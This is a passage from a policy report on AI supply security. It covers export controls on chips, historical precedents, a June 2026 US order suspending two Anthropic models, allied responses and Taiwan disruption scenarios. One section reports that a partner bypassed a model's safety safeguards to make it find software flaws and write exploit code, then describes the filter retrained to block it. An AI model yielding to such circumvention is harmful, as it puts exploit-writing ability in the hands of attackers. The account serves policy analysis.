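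China is much further from making its own extreme ultraviolet machines. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed about 250 watts to make its machines practical for large factories. A machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and a stage that positions each wafer to within a few nanometres. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. One suggested that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that restrictions are pointless.

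### What happened to the companies

If export controls cause Nvidia to lose the Chinese market to Huawei, the timing should be visible in Nvidia's accounts. The company's financial years end in January, and its figures for China include Hong Kong.

| Year to January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
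| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue more than doubled in the three years to January 2025, although the first chip rule took effect in October 2022. Nvidia kept selling weaker chips in China, and the country's share of its revenue fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew faster. Its Chinese sales collapsed only in 2025, when first Washington and then Beijing obstructed sales of the H20 chip. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a forecast by the investment research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026, with Huawei holding about 50 per cent.

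Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Export controls surely account for some of that increase. IFP argues that selling Nvidia chips to China would still do little to slow Huawei, because Huawei already sells everything it can make and Beijing can reserve customers for it. In line with this argument, Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent in 2026, at about the time Nvidia's H200 deliveries were growing.

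A supply shortage does not remove the backfire effect, however, because higher prices give Huawei more money for research even if it cannot make another chip. A large, steady flow of Nvidia chips would probably lower those prices. The extra money is modest, since the whole increase in AI chip revenue is $4.5 billion and Huawei spent about $25 billion on research in 2024.

Huawei's research spending also shows why it is hard to attribute Chinese effort to the controls. It grew by about 26 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018, from 41 billion yuan to 102 billion. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, growth slowed, averaging 10 per cent a year from 2018 to 2024, when spending reached 180 billion yuan. But research also rose from 14 to 21 per cent of revenue, so Huawei was giving it priority while American restrictions held back its sales. Critics of the controls have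 a better example in the toolmaker AMEC, which nearly doubled its research spending in 2024, to about 2.5 billion yuan, as Chinese plants looked for replacements for American etching machines.

Export controls hurt American suppliers early on. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) compared American firms whose Chinese customers Washington had placed under export controls with similar firms that had no such customers, before and after each listing. The suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict, an average of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. That implies roughly 150 affected suppliers. Their sales, profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

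The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls, perhaps because they feared further listings. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost buyers with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The study covers only the first few years after the listings and mostly predates the boom in AI spending. Nvidia has since found plenty of other buyers. A maker of specialised components may not have, and a drop in its income could slow American innovation, which is the other part of the argument that controls backfire.

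Evidence on Chinese innovation is mixed. Crosignani and colleagues reported signs that China had increased domestic innovation and bought more from non-American suppliers after the controls. But *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and colleagues (2024), found that American sanctions lowered the quality of Chinese firms' patents, mainly because those firms worked less with American inventors. Firms can spend more on research and still produce weaker patents if their engineers are repeating work that foreigners have already done. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since a company that expects further sanctions may keep its methods secret.

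*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and colleagues, 2025) examines China's own restrictions on rare-earth exports around 2010. Innovation and exports grew outside China in industries that rely heavily on rare earths, as companies learned to use the materials more efficiently. So export controls can stimulate research in the countries they are aimed at. Yet China still processed 90 per cent of the world's rare earths more than a decade later, because this innovation did not create refineries elsewhere.

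### Encryption, satellite navigation and COCOM

Critics of export controls often cite the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Washington treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits. In January 1997, a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers. Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

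Encryption was easy and cheap to copy because the mathematics was public and a competent programmer could turn it into software in weeks. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. Chips are much harder to copy, since a chip plant costs billions and depends on skills that can't be learned from a book. The encryption precedent is therefore a much better guide to controls on AI model weights, which anyone can copy once they leak, than to controls on chips.

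Satellite navigation is a closer match to chips in how long it took to copy. The United States never stopped foreigners from using the Global Positioning System (GPS), but until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres, and it could have denied service in a war. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, which began service in December 2016 and had cost about €10 billion by around 2020. China started its BeiDou programme in 1994 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

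Europe went ahead with Galileo even after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, which suggests that relaxing controls may not end a substitution project once a government has come to fear a cutoff. But Galileo's builders had an easier target than Huawei. A satellite system that locates users to within a metre or so remains good enough for most purposes even if GPS improves, whereas an AI chip that was excellent in 2022 is two generations old in 2026. China's main chip fund alone has raised about nine times what Galileo cost, but China has not yet reached parity.

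The closest match to today's AI export controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It covered physical machines, including computers, in a field where the leaders kept improving. In the late 1960s, the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Its first copies entered production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM delivered the originals, and by then IBM had newer models. The copies gave Soviet planners usable computers but kept the bloc following American designs.

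Some companies also evaded COCOM's controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Even without controls, economic problems such as factories' weak incentives to please customers would have slowed the Soviet computer industry. China has a competitive private sector, a huge electronics industry and years of experience with imported machines. Its chipmakers should therefore catch up faster than Soviet ones did, though they need production machines far more complex than anything on sale in 1970.

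### Evidence that would settle the question

Memory will be the first test. CXMT could begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. If its yields rise above 50 per cent and Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks to less than 11 times before 2028, China will be substituting faster than Epoch AI expects. Engineers can take apart new Ascend chips to check whether Huawei is using processors from SMIC and memory from CXMT or still relying on foreign stocks.

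For lithography, whether plants use Chinese machines in production matters more than the number of prototypes. If SMIC used Chinese immersion machines to make chips for paying customers in 2027 or 2028, the case for new controls on ASML's versions would be greatly weakened. The Netherlands has withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, so if chips made with a Chinese EUV machine went on sale before 2030, even the strongest chokepoint would have lasted only about a decade. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies with a broader target of over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

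Such successes would show that China can make substitutes, but not that export controls caused them. Researchers could test this by comparing types of chipmaking machine that the controls cover with types that Chinese plants can still import freely. If Chinese toolmakers have gained market share much faster in the controlled types since October 2022, and their machines work as well as the imports they replaced, the controls have sped up substitution. If their share has risen at a similar rate in both, Beijing's long-standing industrial policy is the better explanation.

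## Can friendly countries count on keeping access?

China looks for substitutes because the US government openly wants to hold it back. US allies have bought American AI assuming that US controls are aimed at other countries. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that treated Canadian and Chinese engineers alike, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide to comply.

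### From the letter to the return of service

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both share one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it as an is-informed letter, the instrument BIS had used on Nvidia's chips. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its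 users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running. Customers who used Fable 5 through another company's cloud also lost access, because the order applied to the developer.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The partners were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used.

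The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly for foreigners. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners, although the licence requirement had gone.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The first letter did not explain the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and described the export control as a last resort.

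Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code. If these results are right, the order didn't stop Chinese hackers from using AI for any of these tasks.

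Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding. But it also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. The two sides may have disagreed more about how much risk to accept than about the facts. Anthropic argues that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so a government that withdraws a model over one narrow trick would have to stop nearly every new release. An official who fears a single catastrophic attack might accept that outcome, but would then have to hold other developers to the same standard, which the government reportedly had no plans to do.

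This led some observers to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Later events only partly support the suspicion, because two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

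Anthropic got its models back by training a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster reports of misuse. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests something more than the voluntary review of new models set up by President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

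### Whether using a model is an export

When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but they never receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that American export law covers this exchange.

The letter cites two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision obviously justifies requiring a licence for a law firm in Canada. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters about chip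 sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The order can stand only if the regulations cover the model and giving someone access to it counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology, but the letter names the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify such an item.

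The government's authority over remote access is less clear. An exporter can send technology abroad or "release" it to a foreigner inside the United States, and the regulations call such a release a deemed export. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access alone is not a release, and its older opinions on cloud computing point the same way. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

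The government could reply that users with access can copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports. The comparison is useful but understates the risk, because distillation can be quick and cheap. But it also takes a very large number of questions, so limiting bulk use would address the risk without cutting off every foreigner.

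Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disputed whether the filters could do this.

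Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which exempts published software. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defence plausible because Fable 5 was on sale to the public. However, Anthropic's best argument is that customers never receive the model, which makes it hard to say that Anthropic has published it. The defence is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

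Sanctions law would not have been a much safer basis for the order. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to bar some cloud services to Russia, but the Act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with less reason to decide the question. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests other companies may also get faster results that way. Foreign customers therefore cannot expect a legal challenge to keep their service running, even when an order's legal basis is doubtful. A future order could also have a much firmer legal basis if Congress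 enacts the Remote Access Security Act.

### Earlier cutoffs and the CLOUD Act

Foreign customers had lost American cloud services before. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, came under European Union sanctions on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts because of the sanctions, without any order from Washington. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services within about eight days of suspending them.

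The International Criminal Court case is less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official but did not say who carried it out. By October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

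| Case | What users lost | Who acted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, 2025 | One official's email | Disputed, after US sanctions | Khan changed provider |
| Nayara, July 2025 | Company email and Teams | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | About 8 days |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5, worldwide | Anthropic, on a US order | 19 days |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, on a US order | 14 days until the first US exemptions, longer for foreign partners |

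A customer that keeps its service can still lose control of its data. An essay that CNAS (2026) and Lawfare both published distinguishes the "kill switch", which stops a service, from the "long arm", which forces an American provider to hand over data it holds abroad. The long arm rests mainly on the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

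Under the CLOUD Act, American investigators generally still need a judge's warrant to read the content of messages. Providers can also challenge some demands that conflict with the laws of countries that have agreements with Washington under the act, such as Britain and Australia. But in June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

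A government can encrypt stored files with a key that its provider does not hold. This helps less with AI, because a model normally has to process readable text to answer a question about it. If the government runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it avoids both foreign legal demands for its data and the risk of having its access cut off, but it gives up the best closed models.

### How allies and companies responded

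G7 leaders met in France a few days after the shutdown. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called the shutdown Washington's first effective use of a "kill switch" on foreign access to AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) it proved that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

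At the summit, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). The talks produced no guarantee. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since then (*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, 2026).

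The European Union had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, then went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration. He warned that limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). According to Reiners, Viola's main request was a promise of future access to American chips and models, and he came home without one. The EU had received only an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American chip controls.

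In Brussels, the shutdown strengthened support for rules that the Commission had already proposed. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes four levels of freedom from foreign control, which public bodies would use to rate cloud and AI systems for sensitive work. PYMNTS reports that the Socialist group in the European Parliament wants to go further and make critical private companies assess their dependence on foreign clouds. The EU and Canada have also discussed combining their bargaining power and exploring alternatives to American AI.

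Some companies started preparing for another cutoff. HSF Kramer advised businesses to check their contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model they depend on. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. That change could make a future order less disruptive for Americans and more dangerous for everyone else. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off American businesses, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic can separate the two groups, that pressure will be weaker.

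The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead. Reiners also thinks Europeans may find cheap Chinese open-weight models irresistible. So far there is much better evidence of political anger than of customers leaving. Moving a ministry's software takes much longer than announcing a sovereignty plan, which a government can do in a week.

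### An emergency measure or a standing risk

Reiners thinks European fears are overblown. In his view, officials reacted hastily to a reported security flaw and used the only tool they had. If they had wanted to coerce allies, they could have found ways that did less harm to profitable American companies. Tech Policy Press also considers a deliberate cutoff of Europe unlikely, because it would damage a trade and investment relationship worth €1.6 trillion in 2023.

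The details of the case support this reading. Washington demanded nothing from allies in return for restoring access. The order covered two models that were three days old, so few organisations could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had improved its filter.

A power station that loses its AI service needs a replacement whether officials acted out of malice or haste. The Commerce Department gave allies no warning of the ban and no exemption from it, although several of them share intelligence with Washington. When it relaxed the ban, it started with American organisations. It then declined to promise the EU that access would continue. CEPA, a Washington think tank, plays down the security risk behind the ban but thinks doubts about American reliability are justified.

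Both readings can be right, because one is about what Washington intended and the other is about what it can do. The June case is strong evidence that allies can lose the newest models for days or weeks without notice, but weak evidence that the United States would cut off an ally for months to win a political concession. A friendly government can therefore reasonably use American AI for most work, as long as its essential services have a fallback of the kind described earlier.

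Woodward and Rogoyski expect the government to use the power again, since officials tend to reuse tools that have worked. If the Commerce Department responds to the next serious security flaw by exempting allied security agencies from the start and explaining its decision, the June order will look like a mistake that officials learned from. If it again restores service to Americans first, allies will have good reason to treat interruptions as a normal risk of buying American AI.

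### What a credible guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that importing countries seek assurances like those governments already use for energy and defence supplies. Under these assurances, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt certain allied users and provide remedies if it broke these commitments.

With published criteria, customers would have known in June whether one narrow way around a model's safeguards was enough to cut off access to the model. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the improvised use of export controls on the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. But a new law would not necessarily reassure foreign customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers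 to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. The bill's shutdown power would cover only severe cases, but the Commerce Department would keep its own powers.

A government can consult its allies without giving them a veto. Even two days' notice of a suspension would let a hospital finish urgent work and switch to another model. In an emergency two days may be too long to wait, so a guarantee of access could allow an immediate suspension that expires after a fixed period unless officials justify it to the allies concerned.

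Exemptions have to be set up before an emergency, because Anthropic could not have identified every allied cyber defence agency and electricity company in 90 minutes. Governments and developers would need to agree on a list of users, verify their identities and give them separate accounts that stay open when general access closes. National cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident response teams are the obvious candidates. Chatham House warns that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a security gap between those countries and the rest.

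Remedies are difficult because ordinary contracts seldom cover a shutdown that the law requires. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may fail for this many hours a year:

0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18.5 days (444 hours), roughly 50 times that allowance. A subscription refund would not cover the work customers lost, and the developer had to stop the service under a government order. A stronger remedy would make that government bear some of the cost.

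A supplier's promise is credible only if the supplier would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the earlier example based on Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier that had promised to demand at most 24 could gain 6 by demanding 30 instead, so it would have to lose more than 6 for breaking its word. A government loses very little by breaking an informal assurance from one official. It loses more by breaking a treaty or an act of Congress, or an agreement that lets allies withhold something in return. The EU could have asked for such an agreement when Washington wanted its support on critical minerals, but it joined Pax Silica without one.

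The most reliable protection would be a working copy of the model in the allied country. An article in Fortune (2026) with ties to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, argues that customers should be able to run the same system on another cloud or their own machines if outside services stop, and that the provider should have no remote access. Cohere would benefit if buyers adopted these conditions, but the conditions do address what went wrong in June.

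American developers would be reluctant to send a model's weights abroad because thieves could copy them. The weights are also the part of a model that export law covers most clearly, so the guarantee would have to include an export licence granted in advance. Washington could later revoke the licence and refuse updates, but the ally could keep running a copy it controlled. Developers might accept this more readily for a model one generation behind their best, which would still be a useful backup.

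Such a guarantee would not remove American legal power over American-owned services, and the CLOUD Act would still apply to data that an American provider controls. But the guarantee could influence what allies build. CNAS argues that it would matter most now, while the EU is still writing its rules and its biggest AI investments are only planned. Once Europe has paid for its own systems, it may keep them whatever Washington promises, as it did with Galileo.

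## How exposed is AI to war, disaster and shortage?

An American guarantee of access would not help an ally if the chips could not leave Taiwan. Supply can also fail because a missile hits a data centre, an earthquake stops production or other customers have already bought a factory's output. A blockade of Taiwan would be deliberate, but the state imposing it would not be the one selling the chips, so good relations with the supplier would not protect customers.

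### What a blockade or war would stop

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that China has begun using military exercises to practise a possible blockade. Bloomberg Economics (2026) considers a total blockade or an invasion unlikely for now. It expects further tension short of a crisis, and estimates that this tension would cost about 0.2 per cent of global output.

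Bloomberg Economics also publishes the most detailed estimates of the worse cases. It adds up losses from missing chips, disrupted trade and falling markets. Without Taiwan, the world would have 62 per cent less capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent less for older ones. Bloomberg assumes that a blockade would cut production by similar shares, about 60 per cent for smartphones and similar electronics and 30 per cent for cars and home appliances. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, all trade between China and the United States ends, and investors panic about as much as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

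Two other estimates help to check these results. One is from the Institute for Economics and Peace, published by Vision of Humanity, and the other is from the research firm Rhodium Group, cited in the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*

| Estimate | Event | World loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of output |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | War | $10 trillion |
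| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | 5.3% of output, or about $5.9 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of output |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | $1.6 trillion, in chip-using industries only |

The two estimates for a full blockade differ on both the size of the loss and where it would fall. The Institute for Economics and Peace expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40 per cent, while Bloomberg Economics expects 12.5 per cent but a far larger loss elsewhere. Bloomberg's assumption that the blockade lasts a year probably inflates its figure, because its analysts expect a blockade to end much sooner. But the figure could also leave out some losses, because a factory that lacks one essential chip may have to stop completely, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than the model assumes.

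Even so, a blockade would do much more damage than the one deliberate cutoff for which there is a comparable estimate. Bloomberg Economics puts the American loss at 3.2 per cent of output, or about $1 trillion, against the $3.1 billion that the US Geological Survey expects from a complete stop to Chinese gallium exports:

3.1 billion / 1 trillion ≈ 0.3 per cent

If the chance of a blockade in a given year is above 0.3 per cent, its expected cost is higher than the cost of a gallium cutoff that is certain to happen. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a rare earth cutoff would cost more than a gallium cutoff, and most of the blockade's cost would fall on industries other than AI.

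A blockade of Taiwan would stop the growth of AI computing long before it interrupted existing AI services. Chip inventories would run out within weeks, by Bloomberg's estimate, and server makers would have to stop work. But data centres outside Taiwan would keep running on the chips they already had, which firms typically replace every three to six years. By contrast, the American order on Anthropic's models took effect within hours.

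An earthquake in Taiwan would probably disrupt chip supplies less than a blockade. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day. A blockade could keep its plants idle for much longer because they need imported energy and materials. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could then take months.

### What plants outside Taiwan could replace

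Arizona is TSMC's only foreign site that makes processors advanced enough for current AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first plant there is increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips. The second should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive said in April that a second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, would make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, but in June Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, listed that project as stalled. The plant in Dresden, Germany, will make only chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, which suit cars and factory equipment.

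How much Arizona could replace depends on how many wafers Nvidia needs. About 63 processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. If 70 per cent of them work and each finished chip uses two, as the B200 does, a wafer yields:

63 × 0.7 / 2 ≈ 22 chips

Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 would take about 268,000 wafers, or 22,000 a month. Estimates of output at TSMC's Arizona plant vary widely. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* gives an initial 10,000 wafers a month, rising towards 30,000. Another trade blog gives 90,000 to 100,000, which is hard to believe for a single new plant. At 20,000 wafers a month, the plant could make nine-tenths of Nvidia's processors if Apple and AMD gave up their share, or three-tenths if Nvidia got a third of the wafers.

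The processors would then need packaging, and here the supply outside Taiwan is much smaller. TSMC does nearly all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and other firms have only about 10 per cent of the market. The scarcest step limits the number of finished chips:

smallest of (processors 30 to 90 per cent, packaging 10 per cent) = 10 per cent

Plants outside Taiwan could therefore supply about a tenth of a normal year's AI chips, or 590,000 of Nvidia's. The figure may be lower, because some of TSMC's packaging rivals also work in Taiwan. It could rise after some months if companies such as Intel converted other packaging lines. Nvidia would also have to keep making its older designs, because Arizona will not offer the 3-nanometre process until late 2027. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and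 AMD are moving their AI chips to that process in 2026.

A cutoff would also shrink the American lead over China in new chips. Those 590,000 chips are equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s. That is 2.6 times Huawei's expected output for 2026, compared with 26 times in a normal year. Huawei relies on foreign memory and parts, so it could lose output too. The United States would still have a far larger stock of chips already in use.

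TSMC says that Arizona will eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Packaging has to keep up for this to help. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 in 2028. If TSMC still has 90 per cent of the market in 2028, plants outside Taiwan would need this much capacity to package a third of the world's AI chips:

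260,000 / 0.9 / 3 ≈ 96,000 wafers a month

That is about three-quarters of what TSMC has today. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that in June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging in the United States. The agreement addresses the right problem, but Amkor would have to build very quickly to reach a third by 2028.

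### Why dependence hides in intermediate goods

An American official who counted only chip factories would miss the dependence on packaging. Trade in rare earths follows the same pattern. Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied trade from 2007 to 2023 in 168 categories of goods linked to rare earths in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*. They used a language model to suggest which goods are used to make others, and kept only the links that trade statistics supported.

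They measured each country's reliance on imports, the concentration of its suppliers and its "systemic trade risk", which also covers its suppliers' suppliers. Suppose a country buys all its magnets from a neighbour with a political stability score of 80 out of 100, and the neighbour buys all of its own from a country that scores 30. The risk index counts the neighbour's instability and then a share of the instability behind it:

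(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34

If the neighbour's supplier also scored 80, the total would be 0.24, but the importing country's customs records would look identical in both cases. (The full index adds 1 to every country's score.)

Countries relied more on imports, and on fewer suppliers, for intermediate goods such as magnets and advanced ceramics than for the whole range of goods. Systemic risk rose in every group of countries between 2007 and 2023, although direct reliance on imports and the concentration of suppliers barely changed. A government that tracked only its direct suppliers would have missed this increase.

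Klimek and colleagues also found that countries with high systemic risk in intermediate goods later gained less ground as exporters. But the relationship was almost as strong across all goods (a coefficient of −0.36, against −0.37 for intermediate goods), so it does not show that intermediate goods are a special obstacle to growth. The case for watching them rests on the findings about imports and suppliers. The study is also about instability, and supply can be at risk in stable places too, such as a country whose government bans exports or an island with a hostile neighbour.

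### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory is an intermediate good too, and in 2026 it ran short without a war or an export ban. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder. If a plant that makes 100 units of ordinary memory moves 30 per cent of its wafers to HBM, it makes:

70 units of ordinary memory + 10 units of HBM = 80 units

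AI companies get the extra HBM because they can pay more. They also order years ahead. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity for both working memory and storage chips (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

IDC's forecast of December 2026 shows what this means for other buyers.

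| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Change in average phone price | | +28.7% | +16.5%, to $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | | 255 million | 227 million |

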